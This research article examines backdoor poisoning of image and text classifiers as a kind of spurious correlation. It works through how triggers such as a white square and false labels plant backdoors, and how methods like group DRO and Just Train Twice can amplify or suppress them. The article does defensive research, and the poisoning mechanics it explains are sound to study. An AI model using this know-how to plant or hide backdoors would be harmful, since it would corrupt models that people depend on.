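# Methods against spurious correlations as defences against backdoors

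## Shortcuts, backdoors and the groups that define them

A classifier can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the labels in its training data, even one that has nothing to do with the task. Such a feature is called a *spurious correlation*. A model that relies on one has learned a *shortcut*, and it fails when the correlation no longer holds. Most shortcuts arise by accident, from how the world is or how somebody collected the data. A *backdoor* is a shortcut that an attacker plants by altering part of the training set. The finished model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears in the input, and works normally on everything else. Researchers have developed many training methods against accidental shortcuts, and the same methods might also stop planted ones.

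The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) puts spurious correlations and backdoors under one definition. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from sampling, as when every photograph of one class bears a photographer's signature. The survey lists data poisoning as a deliberate way of producing this second kind. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same connection starting from backdoor attacks. If an attacker adds the nonsense word "mb" to favourable film reviews and labels them negative, "mb" comes to predict the negative label, much as "never" predicts contradiction in some datasets of paired sentences. *Be Persistent* (2024) calls it a common belief that a backdoor is a shortcut inside the network.

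### A natural shortcut: Waterbirds

The usual test case for accidental shortcuts is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The *spurious attribute* is the background, which shows either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

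A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) gives their sizes in the 4,795 training images:

| Label | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are *counterexamples*, images that contain the shortcut feature but whose correct label differs from the one the shortcut predicts. There are only 240 of them, and much of the work on Waterbirds tries to increase their influence on the trained model.

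In ordinary training they count for little. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the baseline for every other method, looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples. Grouping the terms of that average shows what each group contributes:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

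Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group *g* and $\hat{R}_g$ is the average loss on them. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or about 1.2%. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%.

That alone does not explain why a network capable of recognising birds would rely on the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* collects several reasons. A set of images and labels does not specify which feature the labels describe. The background may be easier to learn than the bird, or less noisy. A very large network can also follow the shortcut on most images and memorise the exceptions. Measurements by Sagawa and colleagues suggest memorisation. Their ERM model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images. Its *worst-group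 accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classified worst, was 60.0%.

### A planted shortcut: the white square

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration of backdoors in neural networks. The attacker stamps a small pattern on copies of some training images and gives those copies the label that the pattern should trigger. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, used this kind of attack on Waterbirds itself, which allows an unusually direct comparison between shortcuts and backdoors. They put a white 25-by-25-pixel square near the bottom right corner of pictures of landbirds on land and labelled those pictures "waterbird".

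The square is the *trigger*, and "waterbird" is the *target label*. A *poisoned example* is a training example that carries both. The *poison rate* is the share of poisoned examples in the training set, here 1%, or about 48 images. Studies differ widely on this setting: He and colleagues poisoned 20% of their text datasets. Adding up the group shares that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues report, and sorting the images by trigger instead of background, gives a second table:

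| Label in the training set | No white square | White square |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 75.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird | 23.2% | 1.0% (all of them really landbirds) |

The upper right cell, for images with the trigger and a correct label other than the target, is empty. A landbird with a white square, labelled as a landbird, would belong there. Such an image would be a counterexample to the backdoor, and a standard backdoor attack provides none. The lower left cell holds more than a thousand ordinary waterbirds, which show that a bird can be a waterbird without a square but give no information about how to label a bird that has one.

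This is a *dirty-label* attack, because its poisoned examples have false labels, and these change which classifier is optimal under ERM. On the original Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the bird makes no training errors, while the background rule makes 240. On the poisoned set, the bird-only classifier makes about 48 errors, one on each poisoned image, while a classifier that uses the bird *unless there is a white square* makes none. A defence therefore has to arrive at a model that fits the training data worse than the backdoored one does.

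In a *clean-label* attack, the poisoned examples keep their true labels. For instance, an attacker might stamp the square only on pictures of waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the bird makes no training errors, so it fits the data as well as the backdoored one does. But the upper right cell is still empty, so relying on the square causes no training errors either.

Some attackers add counterexamples to the shortcut to make a backdoor harder to spot. These *cover samples* carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) contrasts strong backdoors, which have no cover samples, with weak ones, which do. Counterexamples can also arise when the trigger is something that occurs in ordinary pictures. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a training set in which every photograph taken on a cloudy day has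 the target label, so that cloudy weather becomes the trigger. It notes that examples that break the pattern weaken the shortcut. In both cases, the attacker still has a large influence on the number of counterexamples.

### What the defender is missing

Someone who trains on Waterbirds knows that the background is the problem and has a label for the background of every image, but someone who trains on a poisoned dataset does not know what the trigger is and often does not know whether there is one. Some methods from research on shortcuts may still help, because they need neither group labels nor a description of the shortcut in advance. An *identification model* is a first model whose errors or losses are used to guess which examples belong to a minority group. A *bias-only model* is a deliberately weak model meant to learn the shortcut and little else, so that a stronger model alongside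 it can learn the rest.

Someone must still choose the settings for such methods, and this is harder for a defender than the benchmarks suggest. In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes them, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a researcher can see whether a setting helps the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues concede that tuning might be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor defender cannot rely on a ready-made development set, because a realistic defender has no clean data and does not know the trigger. They list this as one of two differences between backdoor defence and the removal of ordinary bias.

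The other difference they name is false labels. When a method for natural shortcuts gives more weight to a waterbird on land, that example is correctly labelled. In a dirty-label attack, the unusual example may be a landbird falsely labelled as a waterbird, and giving it extra weight strengthens the backdoor, as experiments on poisoned Waterbirds confirm.

Reweighting could not make up for the missing counterexamples even if the defender had correct labels and knew the trigger, because a cell with no examples has no influence at any weight. A defender who knew about the white square could create the missing images by stamping it on landbirds and labelling them correctly. Without that knowledge, the defender has to remove the examples that support the backdoor from the data or keep the model from learning it.

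Unlike a naturally occurring spurious correlation, a backdoor is made by an attacker who can respond to a defence. Gu and colleagues point out that their attacker can choose a trigger that people are unlikely to notice. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, triggers are indistinguishable from features that were there already. Its example is a tennis ball, which works as a trigger on the image dataset ImageNet although nobody tampered with the data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports similar "natural backdoors" in models of program code. Certain tokens had become tied to a label in clean but biased data, and deleting such a token from a trigger weakened the attack far more than deleting other tokens did. If the 2023 paper's argument is right, no defence can work from the data alone. It needs some assumption about what sets a trigger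 apart, for instance that networks learn it sooner than the real task, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Two measures of success

A method against shortcuts succeeds when it raises worst-group accuracy, preferably with little loss in average accuracy. A backdoor defence is judged on two measures. *Clean accuracy*, the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, should stay the same. The *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label, should be low.

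How low the attack success rate can fall depends on which inputs a study counts. He et al. insert the trigger into test texts and measure how often the model predicts the attacker's label. Panaitescu-Liess et al. count only inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, which excludes the model's ordinary mistakes. In the film-review experiments of Liu et al., a model that had never seen a poisoned example still had an attack success rate of 11% for inserted words and 25% for sentences rewritten in a particular syntax. A defence that lowers the rate to 20% may therefore have failed against inserted words but fully succeeded against rewritten sentences.

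The attack success rate resembles a worst-group measure. If the Waterbirds test set had an extra group of landbirds with white squares, accuracy on that group and the attack success rate over the same images would add up to 100%, because there are only two labels. The test set has no such group, so worst-group accuracy does not measure the backdoor's effect. In experiments on handwritten digits by Gu and colleagues, backdoored networks had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, so held-out images without the trigger could not expose them.

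In practice, too, a method can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran their attack on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender. After training with a method that upweights the examples a first model got wrong, worst-group accuracy was 79.3%, but the attack success rate was 97.7%. On a tenth of the same dataset, they tried EPIc, a poisoning defence that discards outlying examples during training. The attack success rate fell to 0.1% with overall accuracy at 94.0%, an excellent result by the standards of backdoor research, but worst-group accuracy was 40.5%.

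### Prevention and removal

A defender can act at different stages. *Prevention* means training a model on the poisoned data without letting it acquire the backdoor, which *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* calls "robust learning". *Removal* means trying to take the backdoor out of a finished model, usually by changing some of the weights. (A third option is to filter suspicious inputs when the model is in use, which leaves the backdoor in place.) As Liu and colleagues note, the defender's options depend on what the attacker controls. If the attacker can only add examples to the training set, the defender still controls training and can attempt prevention. If the attacker supplies the model, only removal is left.

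Most methods against spurious correlations change how a model trains, so they are naturally suited to preventing backdoors. Success at prevention does not imply success at removal, because a trained model may hold the backdoor in parts that the repair leaves unchanged. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on American traffic signs and then retrained only its last three layers, from scratch, on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, whereas a network first trained without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. In the earlier layers, the neurons that had responded to the trigger on American signs still responded to it.

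## Group-robust training and the unknown trigger group

ERM neglects small groups because they contribute little to the average loss. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. It is a standard method when every training image has a label for the spurious attribute. It is also a good starting point for backdoors because it shows that a defender would need to know which training images contain the trigger.

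### How group DRO works

Sagawa and colleagues look for the parameters that solve

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

where $\hat{R}_g$ is, as before, the average loss on group *g*. The group sizes have disappeared from the formula, so the 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. An equivalent problem uses a weighted average over the groups, with the weights that make this average as large as possible:

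$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g\,\hat{R}_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, so both problems have the same solution. The weighted form is more convenient for training because the weights can change gradually. At each step the algorithm draws a group at random, draws an example from it, and multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on that example:

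$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big)$$

The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on θ, scaled by $q_g$. Suppose the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.01, and two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 2 and 0.1. After 100 draws from each, the high-loss group has about 6.7 times the weight of the other. As the model improves on that group, the group's weight grows more slowly. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every iteration, was unstable.

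With default training settings the objective may achieve little. A large network can fit every training image, so the loss goes to almost zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop their networks from fitting the training set perfectly. They either raised the ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual strength, or stopped training after a single pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy on test images shows how much depends on this:

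| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When a network cannot fit all its training data, ERM leaves the small groups poorly fitted, which is why regularization alone makes the ERM results worse. A further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, on the grounds that a network overfits small groups more than large ones. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

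Two simpler methods use the same labels. *Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so every group has the same total influence. A waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. *Subsampling* discards examples until the groups are equal in size, which on Waterbirds would leave 56 images per group, or 224 out of 4,795. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) still uses both as baselines alongside group DRO, and notes that all three need labels for the spurious attribute. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs (64.8% against 66.4%, with group DRO at 77.7%). Groups given equal weight can still have different losses because some are harder to fit.

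### When the groups are only partly right

All of this assumes that the group labels are correct. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption on CelebA by replacing the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% for ERM. A proxy can evidently be enough if it is closely related to the real attribute.

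Other errors are much more damaging. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) illustrate one with points in a plane. The horizontal position is the feature that should determine the class, the vertical position is a spurious feature, and each class has a small subclass in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong class. If the groups mix these subclasses with the larger ones, group DRO can fail, because it can only raise or lower the weight of a whole group.

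They explain the failure with a spurious attribute *S* and a label *Y*, both either 0 or 1. In group A, every example with *S* = 1 has label 1, while the examples with *S* = 0 have both labels equally often. In group B, every example with *S* = 0 has label 0, while the examples with *S* = 1 have both labels equally often. The counterexamples to "*S* = 1 means label 1" are all in group B, so group B seems to need more weight. But group B is also where *S* = 0 always means label 0, and the extra weight strengthens that correlation. A short calculation shows that no compromise helps. If both values of *S* are equally common in each group and group A has weight *q*, then

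$$P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}0) = \frac{1+q}{2} - \frac{q}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The correlation is equally strong at every *q*.

Zhou and colleagues set up the same problem in CelebA. In one group, all the men had dark hair and the women were evenly split between dark and blond; in the other, all the women had dark hair and the men were evenly split. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with correct groups but 42.9% with these, only slightly above ERM's 40.1%.

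Their remedy, *group-conditional DRO*, weights individual examples as well as groups. Periodically, it sorts the examples in each group by loss and upweights those with the highest losses, taking a smaller fraction from larger groups. With the mixed CelebA groups it reached 82.9%, although its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 95.9% for ERM. On a dataset of abusive tweets, with groups from a clustering algorithm, it reached 45.1%, compared with about 34% for both ERM and group DRO.

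This helps with accidental shortcuts, but it assumes that the examples with the highest losses are the ones that break the shortcut and that their labels are correct. Neither assumption is safe if an attacker has contributed to the data.

### Groups that record the background and not the trigger

The effect on a backdoor depends on what the defender knows. The three cases below, including their figures, are derived from the training objective and the group sizes on poisoned Waterbirds, not measured. They assume a network that can recognise both birds and white squares, and that treats images of the same kind alike instead of memorising each one.

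In the most realistic case, the defender has background labels and does not know about the white square. The poisoned images, which really show landbirds on land, count as waterbirds on land because of their false labels. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues give the shares: genuine waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the poisoned training set and poisoned images 1.0%. The poison therefore makes up

$$\frac{1.0}{1.2+1.0} \approx 45\%$$

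of the very group that a group-robust method is supposed to protect. If reweighting gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, the poisoned images receive about 11% of it, up from 1%. Group DRO can go further. If it puts nearly all its weight on this group for a while, almost half of the training signal comes from the attacker.

Learning the trigger also lowers the group DRO objective. A network that ignores the square cannot distinguish the poisoned landbirds on land from the real ones, so it must give them all the same probability *p* of being waterbirds. The loss on real landbirds on land is then −ln(1 − *p*), and the poison contributes 0.45 × (−ln *p*) to the loss of the group labelled as waterbirds on land. The larger of the two is smallest when *p* is about 0.37, where both are about 0.46. A network that uses the square can bring every group's loss close to zero, which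 lowers the objective by about 0.46. Under ERM, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.05. Strong regularization, which group DRO needs anyway, may add to the problem, because a network that cannot memorise the 48 poisoned images has to fit them with a rule, and the square provides a simple one.

This depends on which group the poisoned images join. If the attacker uses landbirds on water instead, the false labels put these images in a group with about a thousand genuine waterbirds on water, where they make up only 4% of the group. Reweighting then leaves them with 1.1% of the total weight, almost exactly what they had before. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which groups are easiest to learn and chooses accordingly. An attacker who knew nothing about the groups would benefit less from a defender's use of group DRO. But if they poisoned landbirds in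 Waterbirds at random, more than half of the poisoned images would still join the small group of waterbirds on land, because most landbirds in the dataset are on land.

Group-conditional DRO does not help here. It can weight the examples within a group differently, but only according to their losses, and a network that has not yet learned the trigger has a high loss on the poisoned images. It also gives every example a minimum weight, so it can never drop one.

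### A known trigger without counterexamples

Now suppose that the defender knows which training images have a white square and groups the images by label and square. Group DRO normally requires this information. The group of correctly labelled landbirds with a square is still empty, so the maximum is taken over the other three groups. The objective therefore depends on how the network classifies landbirds with a square only through images that carry the attacker's label.

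The remaining group with a square consists entirely of poison. A network that goes only by the bird misclassifies all of it, so this is the worst group and group DRO raises its weight until the network learns the trigger. Reweighting has a similar effect:

| How the defender forms groups | Poison's share of total weight, ERM | Poison's share, equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| Label and background, poison among waterbirds on land | 1.0% | 11.4% |
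| Label and background, poison among waterbirds on water | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Label and trigger | 1.0% | 33.3% |

Perfect knowledge of the groups thus produces the worst result in the table. The only helpful weight for the poison is zero, which amounts to deleting it. Zhou and colleagues state the general condition that some mixture of the training groups must reproduce an ideal distribution in which the spurious attribute is independent of the label. No mixture can do this if a necessary group is missing.

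A clean-label attack is a slightly smaller problem for group DRO. A network that classifies by the bird alone already fits the poisoned images, so nothing in particular makes group DRO raise their weight. But the objective does not favour that network over a backdoored one either.

### Making the missing group

Stamping the known trigger, a square, on correctly labelled landbirds fills the previously empty group of landbirds with a square. Against a clean-label attack, this turns the backdoor into an ordinary shortcut. The square now appears on both waterbirds and landbirds, so it no longer determines the label, and group DRO has a group on which relying on the square raises the loss. There is no obvious reason for group DRO to work less well here than on the original Waterbirds.

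A dirty-label attack complicates this defence because the poisoned images are still in the training set. They show the same thing as the new images, landbirds with white squares, but have the opposite label. Let *p* be the probability that the network assigns to "waterbird" for such an image. The loss is −ln *p* in the poisoned group and −ln(1 − *p*) in the new one, and the larger of the two is smallest at *p* = 1/2. Group DRO minimises the larger loss regardless of group size, so it would leave the network at *p* = 1/2 for triggered landbirds, however many correctly labelled copies the defender adds. ERM weights each group by its size. With 48 poisoned images and 912 correctly labelled ones, its loss is lowest at *p* = 5%, so ERM works better than group DRO in this case.

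The defender can make group DRO work by stamping the square on real waterbirds too. If 1,000 of these are added to the group labelled "waterbird with a square", the poison makes up under 5% of that group and the best *p* falls to about 0.1, which clearly favours the correct label. But a defender who can identify the 48 poisoned images by their white squares can more easily delete them, without needing a min-max objective.

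Stamping is still useful when deletion is impossible or impractical, for example when a defender receives a finished model and has no training set to clean. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) proposes a method for a similar case. It inserts triggers drawn from a distribution into clean examples and trains the network to give the same predictions and internal representations with and without them, while a standard classification loss preserves accuracy on the clean examples. These pairs substitute for the missing group. Comparing two versions of one image gives the network a more direct training signal than group DRO could get from group averages. Using clean data also avoids the conflict between true and false labels.

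The defender does not have to know the trigger in advance if they can reconstruct it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a review of the overlap between the two fields, mentions reverse-engineering the trigger as one way to mitigate a backdoor. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) expresses the shortcuts it finds as readable logical rules, which can serve both as group labels and as templates for altered examples. If a rule happened to capture a trigger word, the defender could use it to fill the empty cell. Both approaches depend on an accurate reconstruction, because a network trained to ignore a white square in one corner may still respond to the attacker's slightly different square.

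A network could do well on the new group and still detect the trigger internally. *BiasFlow* (2026) cautions that high worst-group accuracy does not show that a network's internal features are independent of the spurious attribute. The last layer may have stopped using a feature that earlier layers still compute.

### What experiments there are

No published experiment appears to have run group DRO on a backdoor benchmark with the trigger as the group attribute. The 2025 review notes that only a few studies approach backdoors as spurious correlations, and proposes that methods from one field "could be adapted" to the other. The second and third cases above remain untested.

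There is better evidence on the first. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested GEORGE, which infers the groups by clustering a first network's internal representations and then runs group DRO on the clusters. On Waterbirds with 1% poison, the smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisoned images and 93.4% of the genuine waterbirds on land, so it was nearly the mixed group of the derivation. The attack success rate was 15.8%, compared with 0.4% when the researchers manually removed the poisoned images from that cluster so that group DRO did not amplify them. With 2% poison, the rates were 52.5% and 0.7%. These results agree with the direction of the derivation, but the derivation alone would have suggested a more successful attack, because a network that minimized the objective perfectly would respond to every square, and real training stops well short of perfect minimization.

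*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) applies a relative of group DRO to poisoned data. The method protects a model against every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data, so it needs no groups. It addresses attacks that flip labels without a trigger. These mostly reduce overall accuracy, so success against them is little evidence that the method would stop a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact.

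### Whether the data can reveal the trigger

Group DRO works only if somebody supplies the groups, so a defender would want to identify the trigger from the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible without further assumptions. In one of their examples, they pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the trained model's prediction towards "cat". Every training image was plausible and every label was true, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag these pictures.

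A short argument supports the claim, which the examples illustrate more than prove. Two training sets could be identical even though an attacker added the hats in one and people happened to photograph cats in hats for the other. A detector that uses only the data must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Doing better requires information from outside the data, such as how often cats wear hats.

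The argument is strongest for natural-looking triggers with true labels. It is weaker for a landbird with a white square and the label "waterbird", which a person who knows birds would notice at once. This is not strictly a counterexample, because knowledge of birds comes from outside the dataset, though it shows that the missing information is sometimes easy to get. Group labels are also outside information, but labels for the background describe the wrong feature, since the defender needs to know about the trigger.

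A defender who wants to prevent a model from relying on hats does not need to know who put them there. Methods against spurious correlations therefore never try to tell an attack from an accident, which is impossible in the example. They need to tell features that belong to the task from features that do not, but this is impossible for the same reason, since nothing in a set of images and labels marks the beak as relevant and the hat as irrelevant. The problem applies to shortcuts in general, and research on shortcuts has dealt with it by adding assumptions or labels.

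Khaddaj and colleagues examine existing defences and identify an assumption behind each, along with a way to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in a network's internal representations, but an attacker can design poison that does not. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. A large trigger would also hamper a reconstruction that searches for small patterns. Another defence assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones, which is false for some clean-label attacks.

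(A separate line of work reaches a pessimistic conclusion about finished models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers a malicious trainer who holds a secret key and can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Such a trainer does not need to poison any data, so there would be no group to upweight or delete.)

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues choose for themselves is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a feature φ when the training set contains exactly *k* other examples with that feature. The output here is a margin, which is high when the model clearly favours the example's label. The strength is the gain from one more example:

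$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One defence assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in equally many examples. The argument is that an effective backdoor must take the model from not responding to the trigger to responding to it within a limited number of examples, so the trigger's strength must be high at some point in that transition, and that any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

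To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each attack on random halves of the image dataset CIFAR-10 and measured how each training example affected predictions on the others. In seven of eight attacks, ranking examples by estimated strength placed poisoned examples above clean ones at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison, the figure was 60.9%, where 50% would be chance. Each random half already contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the figure to 99.3%. The researchers could see the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, but a defender would have to choose the subset size without that knowledge.

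The resulting defence deletes the examples with the highest scores, usually the top 10%, and trains again. In one dirty-label attack with 1.5% poison, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%. Across all eight attacks, that accuracy was above 83% after the defence, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival defence, which assumes that poison does not help the model on clean examples, usually reduced clean accuracy by less than one point and did about as well against the dirty-label attacks. Against a clean-label attack with 10% poison, however, its accuracy on triggered images was 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the strongest-feature method.

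The assumption that a backdoor is a strong feature seems reasonable for attacks that are meant to be reliable, but small legitimate groups can also be strong features. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of pictures of a rare dog breed, where adding a few more quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A defence that deletes strong features might therefore delete the breed, while a method that upweights rare examples might keep the poison. Few defenders will train 100,000 networks to tell them apart, and methods that need less computation mostly use the mistakes of a single network.

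## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

The smallest groups in Waterbirds are the ones an ordinary network misclassifies most often. Somebody without group labels can therefore train a network and use its mistakes as a rough guide to which images go against the shortcut. On a poisoned dataset, the attacker's falsely labelled images also count as mistakes, at least until the network learns the trigger.

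### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* describes the simplest method of this kind, known as JTT:

1. Train an identification model on the whole training set with ERM, but stop after *T* steps.
2. Collect the *error set* E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a second training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on the second set with ERM, and use only this model.

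The final model in effect minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta;(x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

The first model has to stop training early, because a network trained for long enough fits every image and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and lower when it trained for fewer or more. The method relies on the observation that networks tend to fit the shortcut before its exceptions. The paper had no theoretical explanation for this.

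The error set is a crude substitute for group labels. On clean Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. That is still about 16 times their share of the training data, and it was enough to bring worst-group accuracy fairly close to that of group DRO, which had the true labels:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
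| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

It hardly matters which images from each group are in the error set. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 0.7 points.

JTT needs some group labels to choose *T* and λ. When the researchers chose these settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 group-labelled images was enough, but a defender who does not know the trigger has no group labels.

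### Clusters and graded weights

GEORGE, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), runs group DRO on clusters instead of labelled groups. It clusters each class's activations from just before the last layer of an ERM-trained network. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, which matter most here, so GEORGE splits the data into too many clusters and then discards the spurious ones.

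Sohoni and colleagues argue that this should work whenever it is needed. If a network makes more errors on one part of a class than on another, the two parts must lie in different places relative to its decision boundary, so they are separable to some degree. The same reasoning may explain why the poison and the minority shared a cluster on Waterbirds. Real waterbirds on land and landbirds falsely labelled "waterbird" both look like landbirds to the network, which would put them on the same side of the boundary.

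Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) replaces the yes-or-no error set with graded weights. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network to convergence on 80% of the training data. They then retrain only its last layer on the other 20%, where example *i* has the weight

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat{p}_i)$$

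Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first network assigns to the example's label, and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for unequal class sizes. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one. Before the class correction, γ = 4.4 gives an image whose label has probability 0 about 81 times the weight of one whose label has probability 1. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. AFR needs no early stopping, because even a fully trained network makes mistakes on images it has not seen.

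Because AFR weights images the first network has not seen, its effect on a backdoor should depend on whether that network has learned the trigger. If it has, it confidently gives the attacker's label to the poisoned images among the remaining 20%, so they receive little weight. Otherwise, they receive a lot. AFR would then have little effect on an established backdoor but would strengthen a weak one, as far as retraining the last layer can. This is an inference from the formula, and no backdoor experiment with AFR is available to check it.

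### What the methods flag on poisoned data

In a study first presented at a 2023 workshop, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested JTT and GEORGE on poisoned versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, pretrained on ImageNet, and ran each experiment three times. Besides the white-square backdoor, they tried two attacks without a trigger. A *subpopulation attack* adds falsely labelled images from one group to lower accuracy on that group. *Gradient matching* makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that the trained network misclassifies specific test images, five in this study. The poison rate was 2% for the subpopulation attack and 1% for the other two.

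For JTT, an image counts as flagged if it enters the error set. For GEORGE, it counts if it lands in the smallest cluster.

| Method, dataset | Attack | Poison flagged | Smallest group flagged | Large groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 100.0% | 96.2% | 5.4% |
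| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

The methods found the minority, as intended, but they flagged the poison slightly more reliably. They flagged landbirds on water, a larger minority, at an intermediate rate, which was 36.9% for JTT in the backdoor experiment. On Spawrious, another benchmark for spurious correlations, JTT flagged at least 97.4% of the poison and at most 10.0% of any clean group.

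These rates determine what the second model trains on. In the backdoor experiment on Waterbirds, they imply an error set of about 8.2% of the training images, including 0.985% that are poison. JTT copied each of these 100 times, so the poison's share of the second training set was

$$\frac{100 \times 0.985 + 0.015}{100 \times 8.22 + 91.78} \approx 10.8\%$$

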